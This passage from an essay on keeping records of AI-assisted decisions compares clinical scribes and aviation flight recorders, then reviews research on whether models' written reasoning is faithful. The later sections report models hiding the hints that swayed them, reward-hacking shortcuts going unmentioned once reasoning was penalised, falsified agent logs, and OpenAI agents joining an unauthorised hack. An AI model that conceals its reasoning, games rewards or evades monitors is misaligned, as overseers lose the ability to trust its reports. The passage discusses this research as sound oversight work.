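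Liability gives clinicians reasons both to keep and to delete recordings of consultations. A recording could prove that a doctor gave a warning the patient denies hearing, or that the doctor ignored a symptom the patient mentioned twice. It could also show that the scribe got a dose wrong after the doctor had stated it correctly. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for organisations buying scribes, calls liability for AI "largely uncharted" and warns that it may fall on the NHS organisation by default. A hospital that had deleted the audio and the draft would find it hard to prove that the supplier's software was at fault.

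The same guidance tells hospitals to audit scribes' accuracy continuously, using data they collect independently of the manufacturer. Hospitals can't check for omissions without some recordings. A hospital could keep the audio from a small sample of visits for a few months, which fits NHS England's exception for monitoring, but it would have to remove the promise of deletion from the script for those patients.

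Privacy is a much weaker reason to discard the scribe's first draft. The draft is a page or two of text, and most of it usually ends up in the signed note anyway. Keeping it would let a reviewer distinguish the scribe's words from the clinician's.

NHS England's approach to corrections would work well for any recording a hospital keeps. If a doctor names the wrong diagnosis aloud, the hospital need not alter the audio, which accurately captures what the doctor said. It must mark the statement as wrong in its records, just as a clinician would put a single line through a mistake on paper.

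### Advice from decision-support software

Some clinical software gives advice as well as writing notes. Decision-support systems warn about drug interactions, suggest diagnoses or remind doctors about overdue tests. Kuhn and colleagues report that such systems can improve the process of care, but that there is little evidence they improve patients' health.

The boundary between advice and note-taking is less clear with scribes. NHS England tells buyers to ask whether a product prompts the user with recommended treatments or next steps. A scribe can also introduce a recommendation by mistake. Some of the Ontario products added referrals for therapy or orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and the draft at Davis did the same with aspirin. Unlike a suggestion from decision-support software, the invented aspirin appeared in the plan as if the physician had decided on it. If the physician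 had signed the draft without reading it, the note would have recorded a decision that nobody had made.

The Washington Medical Commission expects a record to reflect the practitioner's decision-making accurately and to make the rationale clear. For software advice, that means noting what the system recommended, whether the clinician followed it, and why. Suppose a program warns a doctor against prescribing two drugs together, and she prescribes them anyway because the patient has taken both for six years with normal blood tests. One sentence noting the warning and her reason would be enough. Without it, a reviewer might conclude that she never considered the warning, because the commission assumes that a significant part of a visit did not happen if the record doesn't mention it.

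Clinicians have less incentive to explain why they followed advice, but a reviewer needs that reason too. A note such as "Started the drug because her kidney function has fallen since March" gives the reviewer something to check against the test results, while "Started the drug the program suggested" does not show whether the doctor agreed with the program or deferred to it.

Requiring a written reason for every alert would bring back the padding that billing rules once produced in notes, and busy doctors would soon type anything to dismiss the prompt. Kuhn and colleagues recommend that software not make clinicians tick a box to confirm something the record already proves. The system can log the advice and the prescription automatically, so the doctor needs to write a reason only when she overrides a serious warning or the advice changes the treatment.

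Hospitals' automatic records of how clinicians respond to AI can be much cruder. At Davis, the scribe's supplier measured the percentage of words physicians changed in each note, but because of technical problems it could supply this figure for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. In those notes, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) untouched. They may have read those 143 notes carefully and found nothing to correct, since about two-thirds of the drafts that physicians checked had no recorded problem. The percentage of words changed is also a poor measure of judgement. A physician could delete the instruction to start aspirin by changing only a few words, or rewrite half a note for style and leave the instruction in.

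Wise suggests that doctors should perhaps keep writing the assessment and plan themselves, even if AI comes to draft the patient's history and medication list. She is mainly concerned with training doctors to think, but this division would also give reviewers the clinician's own account of their reasoning, written at the time, in the two parts of Weed's format where it matters most.

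## Flight recorders and accident investigation

Pilots in an emergency have no time to take notes and may not survive, so large airliners carry two machines that record automatically. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading. New aircraft must monitor at least 88 such measurements, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's guide *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' voices, their radio calls and other sounds, including alarms, engine noise and the clicks of switches.

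Investigators need both the flight data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder. If an engine fails and a pilot shuts down the working one a few seconds later, the flight data show the order of events, but only the voice recording might show whether he misread a dial or his colleague called out the wrong engine. The voice recording isn't enough by itself either, because a pilot who says "flaps fifteen" may not have moved the lever.

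*Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) explains that the first compulsory data recorders, in 1958, scratched a few measurements onto metal foil, where a whole accident could take up a tenth of an inch. After two fatal Boeing 737 crashes, at Colorado Springs and near Pittsburgh, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked for recorders that stored both what the pilots did with the controls and how the rudder and other surfaces moved. If the rudder swings over when nobody has touched the pedals, investigators can look for a mechanical fault. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had repeatedly turned down requests for better recorders, mainly because of cost. In 1997 it largely agreed to this request, but set later deadlines than the NTSB wanted.

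Investigators have to synchronize the two recordings to use them together. A committee that usually includes the NTSB, the FAA, the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union transcribes the voice recording. It takes the local time from time-coded air traffic control tapes. The data recorder also logs each press of a pilot's microphone button, so investigators can match a radio call in the transcript to a moment in the flight data. They then use maintenance records and interviews to learn what happened before the flight.

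### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), is based on good flight data, but no cockpit audio from the flight was available.

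The voice recorder ran whenever the aircraft had power and kept only the latest two hours. Under Alaska Airlines' manual, pilots were supposed to cut the recorder's power after an accident, if possible, by pulling a circuit breaker. They did not, and by the time maintenance staff reached the aircraft, it had recorded over the audio from the flight. The door plug came off at 17:12, and the earliest surviving sound was from 18:31.

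The pilots struggled to hear each other over the rush of air, and the captain and a flight attendant repeatedly failed to reach each other on the interphone. Without the recording, the NTSB could not determine whether anything besides the noise caused these problems while the pilots were wearing oxygen masks, so it couldn't tell whether the remedy was better equipment, procedures or training.

The cause of the blowout was easier to establish. Four bolts should have stopped the plug from moving upwards. Nobody found them, but the bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have caused as the plug tore loose, so the bolts must already have been missing. Lines of dirt and petroleum jelly near the seal showed that the plug had crept upwards over earlier flights. Using acceleration data from the last nine flights, Boeing's engineers estimated that ordinary vibration and movement had at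 one point cut the plug's effective weight from 63 pounds to about 25.

Boeing staff had removed the bolts at the company's factory in Renton, Washington, in September 2023. They needed to open the plug so that workers from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could replace five faulty rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a "removal record" whenever anyone disturbed a finished installation. It would have listed the steps for putting the plug back and the inspections to check them. Nobody created one, so the NTSB rebuilt the sequence from other material, including these items:

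| September 2023 | Source | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Fault record | An inspection found the five rivets |
| 17th, 18:15 | Entry in a system for tracking problems | Managers knew that a removal would need a record "first" |
| 18th, 07:00 | Tracking entry | The door manager reported that a mechanic was opening the "door" |
| 18th, 11:00 | Tracking entry | Spirit's workers could reach the rivets |
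| 19th, 18:39 | Photograph in a text message | The plug was closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions |
| 20th | Final sign-off | An inspector approved the paperwork without looking at the aircraft |

Boeing employees had sent the photograph while discussing how to restore the cabin interior. Like the NEH spreadsheets, it existed only because somebody needed it for the job.

The NTSB never found out who opened the plug, who closed it or why there was no removal record. Badge logs placed the door manager and four of his team at the fuselage on the morning of the opening, but none said they knew who had opened it. Employees didn't typically badge in at their normal work area, so investigators could not use the logs to rule anyone else out. The team's one expert on door plugs was on leave, and nobody from the team was on duty when the plug was closed. Boeing kept its security video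 for 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after the plug was closed.

The NTSB could not identify the people involved, so it could not determine whether they had the training to understand why the record mattered. It could still assess the conditions they worked in, including Boeing's instruction on removals, which was more than 50 pages long and had caused compliance problems for at least ten years. The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause, and also criticised the FAA's supervision.

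Boeing's files from 2018 onwards contained 62 documented openings or removals of door plugs, each with a removal record. The files can't show whether workers documented every opening, because a search can find only the ones they did. The records could also be wrong. On 6 September, a Spirit contractor recorded that the rivets had been replaced, and the mistake was exposed only because Boeing's inspectors independently wrote the same day that they were "just painted over". Spirit later explained that the contractor had confused two aircraft.

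The missing removal record helped cause the accident and also hindered the investigation. If the record had existed, a quality inspector would have had to check the bolts before the aircraft left the factory. An AI decision record could work the same way if, for example, a council's software blocked each refusal until a named officer had compared the model's summary with the applicant's file.

### The move to 25-hour recorders

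In 2017, an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a taxiway in San Francisco and passed over aircraft waiting there. The cockpit voice recorder overwrote the approach before the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was. In 2018, the NTSB recommended voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound. By June 2025, it had counted more than 20 investigations since that recommendation in which voice evidence was lost to overwriting.

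Europe has required 25-hour recorders on larger new aircraft since 2021. Congress followed with a requirement in May 2024, and the FAA issued its rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), in February 2026. According to an August FAA notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, airliners built since 16 May 2025 must already have the longer recorder, and airlines must fit it to older ones by 16 May 2030. Most other aircraft that carry voice recorders, such as business jets, need it only if they are built after February 2027 or, for lighter models, February 2029.

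The FAA estimates that choosing a 25-hour recorder for a new aircraft adds at most $5,209 to the price. Buying new recorders for the existing fleet would cost about $582 million, not counting any difficulties with installation. Similarly, for an organisation buying AI software, it is usually cheaper to specify which records the system must keep before installing it than to replace the system later.

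Pilots and their unions objected to the rule mainly over privacy. They feared that airlines would use the recordings for discipline, that prosecutors would treat errors as crimes, and that 25-hour recordings would include earlier flights unrelated to the incident. Some also expected crews to talk less freely. The FAA replied that its regulations forbid it to use a recording to fine pilots or act against their licences, but admitted that it has no control over a recording once the airline has it back.

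This admission supports the unions' best argument. In *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours*, the president of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, told Flying that the law restrains the NTSB but does not stop airlines from disclosing recordings. ALPA had reason to worry, having fought a 2010 Senate bill that would have let airlines monitor cockpit recordings, as Safety+Health reported in *Pilots association opposes monitoring of flight recorders*. But a rule against misuse by airlines would address this problem more directly than a recorder that erases the evidence after two hours.

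### Why pilots accept being recorded

Pilots accept cockpit recording partly because the law restricts who may hear the recordings. In 1988, just before a Delta jet took off from Dallas, its crew joked about flight attendants' dating habits so that the joke would be on the recorder "in case we crash". The plane crashed moments later; the crew had not set the wings for take-off. The release of the tape embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress then barred the NTSB from publishing cockpit audio, according to WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*. The NTSB may publish a transcript of the relevant parts, normally at a public hearing or when it releases most of its factual reports. Its *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2001) includes a non-disclosure agreement and a log for people who review the transcript.

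A second protection separates safety investigation from blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which sets the international rules for accident investigation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. In the United States, nobody may use the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Plaintiffs have to collect their own evidence, although a judge can let them hear a cockpit recording if they need it for a fair trial.

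Confidential reporting covers mistakes that cause no accident and would otherwise go unrecorded. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA removes the names before anyone at the FAA reads the report. If the person reported an accidental breach within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty. Airlines also analyse data from routine flights under the Flight Operations Quality Assurance programme. ALPA (2026) supported continued FAA oversight of that programme, which suggests that the union objects less to recording than to uncontrolled use of the data.

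The case against this secrecy is serious. The public has to trust a transcript written by a committee that includes the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, all with reputations to protect. A transcript also loses tone of voice. In May 2026, people used AI tools to rebuild cockpit audio from images of sound frequencies that the NTSB had published after a UPS cargo plane crashed in Louisville. One man with no background in audio did it in about ten minutes. Scott Manley, the engineer who had pointed out that this was possible, said the pilots sounded calmer and more professional than in the transcript. The NTSB's chair called posts using the audio "disgusting", and the agency temporarily closed public access to its files on all investigations.

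Critics also doubt the unions' motives. View from the Wing's *Exposed*, an opinion piece on a travel blog, argues that none of the objections to longer recording concerns safety. That goes too far, because flying is less safe if pilots stop talking openly in the cockpit. But protection doesn't guarantee candour. The NTSB was not seeking to punish anyone at Boeing, yet nobody said who had opened the door plug. It could not promise employees that Boeing or a prosecutor would be as lenient.

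On balance, the aviation protections seem worthwhile despite their drawbacks, because they restrict particular uses of the evidence but leave the evidence intact. Investigators hear everything, and a court can still establish the facts. Premature publicity also carries risks. In June 2024 a Boeing executive told journalists that "we know the move crew closed the plug", but at the NTSB's hearing in August she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed it.

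### Hindsight bias

Anyone who investigates a bad outcome knows how things turned out, and that knowledge distorts judgement. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four endings had happened. He then asked everyone how likely each ending had been, given the account.

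People who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among people who believed the Gurkhas had won. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending. In a third, he asked people to predict the answers of others who did not know it. Both groups still overestimated how predictable the reported ending had been.

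Later research is more mixed on whether people can correct for hindsight bias. *Postdiction*, a review of how later events alter perception and memory, calls the bias robust and difficult to remove. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, however, people who knew an outcome gave it a 58.9% chance, then lowered this to 49.2% when asked to judge as if they did not know. This reduction matched the usual size of the bias.

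Another way to reduce hindsight bias is to have people consider outcomes that did not happen. Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave neuropsychologists a patient's case and told some of them the correct diagnosis. Those who had to write down a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who did not. Before looking for signs that a model's answer was wrong, a reviewer of an AI-assisted decision could similarly write down why an officer might reasonably have accepted it.

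These techniques may improve a reviewer's estimate, but they can't recover what a particular person knew or expected. Asking that person isn't reliable either. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, even though they rated events as less foreseeable after learning the outcome, the reverse of the usual effect. A note written before the outcome is the only evidence that hindsight can't alter.

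Between the aircraft's delivery and Flight 1282, a light had come on four times to warn of a fault in the system that controls cabin pressure. Investigators found no evidence linking these warnings to the plug, although in hindsight the warnings look like missed signs of a leak. Stored data from the two latest warnings showed the system detecting a fault in one controller and switching to the other, as designed, and investigators thought a microchip was failing intermittently. They could not rule out a leak too small to disturb the pressure.

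The plug had also moved before the accident, but the NTSB concluded that a pilot on a routine walk-around check could not readily have detected the movement. Investigators removed the bolts from the plug on the other side of the aircraft and measured the gap beneath it. At its widest, the gap was only about half an inch larger than normal, which was hard to notice from the ground.

A reviewer of the housing officer's decision needs the same kind of evidence. If the complainant later became seriously ill, the medical letter will look like the most important page in the file. But at the time it may have been one of forty attachments, and the model may have summarized it as a routine note. To judge the officer fairly, the reviewer has to see the summary and files as the officer had them that day, without the hospital records that arrived later.

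### Black boxes for robots and AI

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", a device like a flight data recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation*, a 2020 paper by Winfield and five colleagues, describes how it would work. The box would continuously store what the robot senses, its internal status, the commands it sends to its motors and the high-level decisions of its AI. Each entry would include the time and date, and new entries would eventually overwrite the oldest.

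The proposal has advanced slowly. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left open what the box should record, how often and over what period, and how to protect privacy. A draft standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), followed. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) noted that designers still had to identify the ethical measures worth recording.

In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) used a working version of such a recorder in a staged accident, in which a volunteer wore a powered frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and witnesses, then compared their accounts with the recorder's data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it. The exercise combined machine data with testimony much as an air accident investigation does, but it was a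 role-play with one device and does not show that the method would work after a real accident.

Falco and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), treated the recorder as one part of a larger system. They proposed that highly automated systems should have a risk assessment before use, keep an audit trail in operation and comply with local rules, with independent auditors checking all three. This is closer to how aviation works, since a flight recorder would be little use without an agency entitled to collect it and interpret its data.

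AI developers are now subject to some reporting rules like aviation's, but there is no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate what they report. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. It exempts the reports from public records requests, a protection similar to aviation's. The law does not require a recorder, and it covers only very serious dangers, so it would not apply to a wrongly refused housing application.

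A more basic problem with the flight recorder comparison is that people know to preserve the evidence as soon as a crash happens, whereas a person harmed by an AI-assisted decision may not find out for months. Overwriting old recordings works tolerably well in aviation because most accidents are obvious, but it has failed in cases like San Francisco, where nobody recognised the danger in time. The housing complaint came after a year, long after a recorder that kept only the latest day of the council's AI use would have erased the ranking.

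Investigators also take a flight recorder away from the airline and read it in their own laboratory. The *Hearsay* experiments showed that the software that runs an AI agent can falsify its own log, so an AI recorder that stayed under the company's control would leave a reviewer dependent on the company under review.

Air accident investigators aim to prevent the next accident, while the housing reviewer must also decide whether the applicant should have had the flat. A promise that nobody would use the record against the council might encourage honest notes, but it would deny the applicant the evidence she needs for a remedy. A general bar on using the record in a complaint or lawsuit therefore could not be carried over from aviation, though some of the protections for cockpit audio could, such as letting a reviewer read private exchanges without publishing them.

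Even a perfect recorder on flight 1282 would have missed the decisive event, which happened in a factory more than three months earlier. With an AI system, that event might be a change the supplier made to the system prompt, or a test that nobody ran before the council started using the model. A log of the officer's session could show the resulting error but not its cause. Boeing's removal record is therefore at least as useful a model as the black box. Under a similar rule, whoever changes an approved system would have to record the change, and someone else would have to check it before the system goes back into use.

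The analogy is weakest for explaining why a machine did something. A flight data recorder stores physical quantities whose effects engineers understand well, so they can calculate how the aircraft should have responded to a rudder movement. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* predicted that a robot's recorded internal states would show "exactly why" it had made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot that checks each action against written rules, because the record can include the rule it applied. A language model performs billions of numerical operations, and engineers cannot yet read a reason from them in the same way.

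## What a model's written reasoning and a rerun can show

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it is natural to read that text as an explanation. A model asked to rank the sixty housing applications might first write a page on which households are overcrowded and whose medical needs are urgent. A reviewer who found this page in the file would probably start with it. Researchers often read such text as an explanation too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 papers that used reasoning text, commonly called "chain of thought" (CoT), in their methods. It estimated that 244 of them also treated the text as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 38%.

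*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning text can fail as an explanation. The model may have settled on its answer before writing any reasons, then made up a justification. Writing may help the model reach the answer even though the words don't describe how it got there. The choice and order of the words may also carry information that a human reader can't see. Researchers test for the last two by damaging or paraphrasing the text and checking whether the answers get worse. They look for made-up justifications by planting a hint.

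### The hint experiment

A researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question and notes its answer, then asks the question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint has probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning text admits this. A model that ignored the hint has nothing to admit, so only the switches count:

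faithfulness rate = switches in which the text acknowledges the hint / all switches

In an influential 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard knowledge tests. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when the models switched their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a reviewer can't assume that a detailed explanation is a frank one. When Anthropic trained models in a setting that rewarded using hints, they used the hints more but mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

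Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, which means that anyone can download and run them. He used 498 questions and found 10,276 switches. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The type of hint made a big difference:

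| What the hint told the model | Switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had taken this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

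The models were worst at acknowledging the two hints that resemble ordinary social pressure, which are also the most likely to appear in an office. A housing officer who adds "I'd expect the Harris family to be near the top" to a prompt gives the model a hint much like the professor's.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the main results, a Claude model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint for the answer. A second method counted any text containing certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and sent only the remaining cases to AI judges. For the professor hint, the first method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. The models probably often named the professor without presenting his opinion as the reason for the answer. A reviewer should be just as careful with reasoning that mentions the officer's remark about the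 Harris family but gives other grounds for ranking them first.

Some of the switches may also have been due to chance. Young asked each question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, at a temperature of zero, but answers can vary between runs even at that setting. If a model would have changed its answer anyway, leaving the hint out of its reasoning was correct.

In another experiment that Young describes, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logical puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A record of such a model's reasoning would make outside influence look almost entirely harmful.

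### Hints in emails and documents

In a real office, the hint may be in material that the software retrieves, such as an email or a note about the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this on 15 models with public weights. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers gave the model evidence of the user's political leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool result. The evidence was sometimes a plain summary and sometimes raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer the preference.

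They then looked at answers that matched the user's preference and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this less often when the evidence of the preference came from a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning did not reliably close it. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

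Some of the answers that matched the user's preference probably did so by chance, rather than because the model tailored them to it. Each question had two sides, and only 43% to 58% of answers took the user's side. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding cases in which the model already took a firm position without the evidence. The comparison between routes is more reliable than the absolute rates because only the location of the wording changed.

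For the housing reviewer, this means the reasoning text is weakest where the officer knows least. She knows what she typed, but she may not know that the software also retrieved an email in which her manager complained about one of the applicants.

### The newest models

In autumn 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", meaning that its written reasoning was less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The model could also complete far more tasks than its predecessors without writing any reasoning, and was better at controlling what its reasoning contained when told to. Davies and Bearman point out that the ability to control this text does not make a model's reasoning unfaithful, but a model would probably need it to hide its reasons deliberately.

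In its own audits, Anthropic continued to find unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. Google said its Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning was harder to monitor than earlier models' but still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". The companies use different tests and mostly run them themselves, so a council can't tell from their results which model's reasoning to trust most.

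Google also published an example of how training can make reasoning text less honest. During training, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and the model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to repair a program might write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning text as well. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

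According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The percentages come from a small training run whose model did not go into any product, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

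Anyone judging that model by its reasoning text would have thought it was improving, because the admissions were disappearing. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A council cannot check how its supplier trained a model, so it would have to ask.

### Using reasoning text as evidence

There is still a good case for saving the text. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that it is too much to expect the text to report every step of a model's thinking. METR compares the text to a scratchpad that the model uses to plan or keep track of a long task. If a model can't compare sixty households without writing down intermediate results, the text will include them. METR's experiments suggested that such text might contain enough information to monitor models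 in practice. This argument is weaker for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can do more without the scratchpad.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents took part in an unauthorised hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring reasoning text would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Davies and Bearman also cite an outside test of 18 leading models, which Mayne and colleagues reported in a paper with a title stating that models' explanations of themselves "help predict model behavior".

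A reviewer can get most of this value by using the text as a source of leads. If the text includes "the letter asks for this household to go first", the reviewer can search the letter for a line in white type. If it gives a child's age as 12, the reviewer can check the application form to see whether the child is 2. Both leads are useful even if the rest of the text is a made-up justification. The reviewer still has to check the letter when the text mentions no hidden instruction, because the experiments show that models often leave out what influenced them.

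The final answer is a poor substitute for the written reasoning. Young searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The search was crude, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room to mention a hint. Even so, an office that saved only the answers would have lost most of the evidence that a hint was present.

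Developers often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so many offices never see the full text. Developers withhold it because competitors could use it to train their own models, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman recommend giving the full text to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government evaluators, and METR has already received it from several companies under agreed terms. A council reviewing one complaint would not normally qualify.

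A summary can omit information that was in the model's written reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the manager's email, the model may have ignored the email, used it without mentioning it, or mentioned it in a sentence that the summary dropped. The file should therefore indicate whether it contains the full reasoning or a summary. Even the full text may be hard to follow, since some models drift into shorthand. When OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning of misbehaving agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside them.

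### Rerunning the grant prompt

A rerun tests the model's behavior rather than its description of its reasoning. If the reviewer adds the missing medical letter to the recorded input and the complainant moves from fortieth place to sixth, the omission probably mattered, regardless of the model's written reasoning.

The unchanged reruns are essential. If the complainant's place varies between fifth and fiftieth across them, a rise of ten places after adding the letter is little evidence that the letter caused it. Similarly, Gema and colleagues compared each answer with the same model's answer to the same scenario without the evidence of the user's preference. They also repeated everything with three seeds, which are numbers that control the software's random choices.

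In the NEH case, the prompt asked whether each grant description related "at all" to DEI. Those two words seem to invite the answer yes. A reviewer who had the right model could measure their effect like this:

1. Draw 200 descriptions at random from the 1,162 that Fox used. A sample of only the strangest answers would exaggerate the problem.
2. Give the model each description with the original prompt 20 times, starting a new conversation each time.
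3. Do the same with "Does the following relate to DEI?", keeping every other instruction, including the limit of 120 characters.
4. For each description, subtract the percentage of yeses under the neutral wording from the percentage under the original, then average the differences.

This takes 8,000 short answers. Alternating between the two wordings would be best, because any change the provider made partway through would then affect both about equally.

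Suppose the model returns yes in 62% of runs with the original wording and 41% with the neutral one. Including "at all" would then have raised the yes rate by an average of 21 percentage points. The estimate for any single grant would be much rougher. If the model returns yes in 10 of 20 runs, the true rate could easily be 22 points higher or lower, and reducing that margin to 10 points takes about 96 runs. The plastics historian's grant would therefore need more runs than each grant needs when the whole sample is tested.

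The same method could test Judge McMahon's suggestion that ChatGPT picked up what the two men wanted from their repeated requests. The reviewer would keep the original wording, enter the descriptions in spreadsheet order in one long conversation, and compare the answers with those from separate conversations. Another test could add a definition of DEI. Each test should change only one element, because the reviewer couldn't tell which of several changes had altered the answers.

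Even a clear result would concern only ChatGPT's answers, not whether DOGE would have spared a particular grant.

A reviewer can also test a model's reasoning by reversing the question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with different reasoning. The housing reviewer could ask whether the complainant's need is greater than the Harris family's and then, in a new conversation, whether the Harris family's need is greater than the complainant's. If both answers are yes, the model's written reasons for either deserve little weight.

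### What a rerun needs

To rerun a decision, a reviewer needs the exact model version and settings, the system prompt, the officer's request and files, anything earlier in the conversation, and the documents and tool results the software added. The reviewer also needs the original output to check whether an unchanged rerun produces something similar. The published evidence in the NEH case seems to lack the model version and the conversations.

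Changed sources are the easiest obstacle to overcome, but only if someone saved what the tool originally returned. The reviewer can then insert last year's rent arrears into the conversation as if the tool had just returned them, instead of letting the model look up this year's. Gema and colleagues used this method in their experiment, writing both the tool call and its result into the conversation before the model continued.

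Measuring random variation requires repeated runs, which costs more, but ranking sixty households fifty times is cheap compared with a lawsuit.

A retired model is much harder to rerun. If the weights are public, the council or its supplier can keep a copy and run it years later. Otherwise, only the developer can run the model again. The reviewer could try the prompt on several other models from the same period. If "at all" raised the number of yeses in all of them, it probably did so in the retired model too, but this would be weak evidence about how that model answered on a particular grant.

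A model can also change while keeping its name. Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39% in Anthropic's study. He suggests three possible reasons: his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the service he used to access the model may have updated it. He couldn't separate these effects. A council that had recorded only "DeepSeek-R1" would have the same difficulty explaining why a rerun gave a different result.

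Altered inputs can also look artificial. Some models in the Gema experiment wrote in their reasoning that they might be taking a test. In one condition, Kimi K2.6 did so in 14.1% of cases, and the researchers removed such cases from most of their analyses. An unchanged rerun doesn't have this problem, because the model receives what it received the first time. When changing an element, the reviewer should make the new version look as ordinary as the old one, for example by replacing the medical letter with a real letter about a milder condition.

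### Steering across many decisions

Some steering can't be found in any single file. Suppose a council uses a model to compare pairs of bids for building work, and the model slightly favours a contractor called Northgate, but only when two bids are close. Every recommendation would be defensible, and a reviewer who read ten files might agree with all ten. The pattern would appear only if someone counted how often the model recommended Northgate when bids were close.

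If fair advice would favour Northgate half the time, the number of decisions needed to detect a higher rate is approximately:

n = [ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

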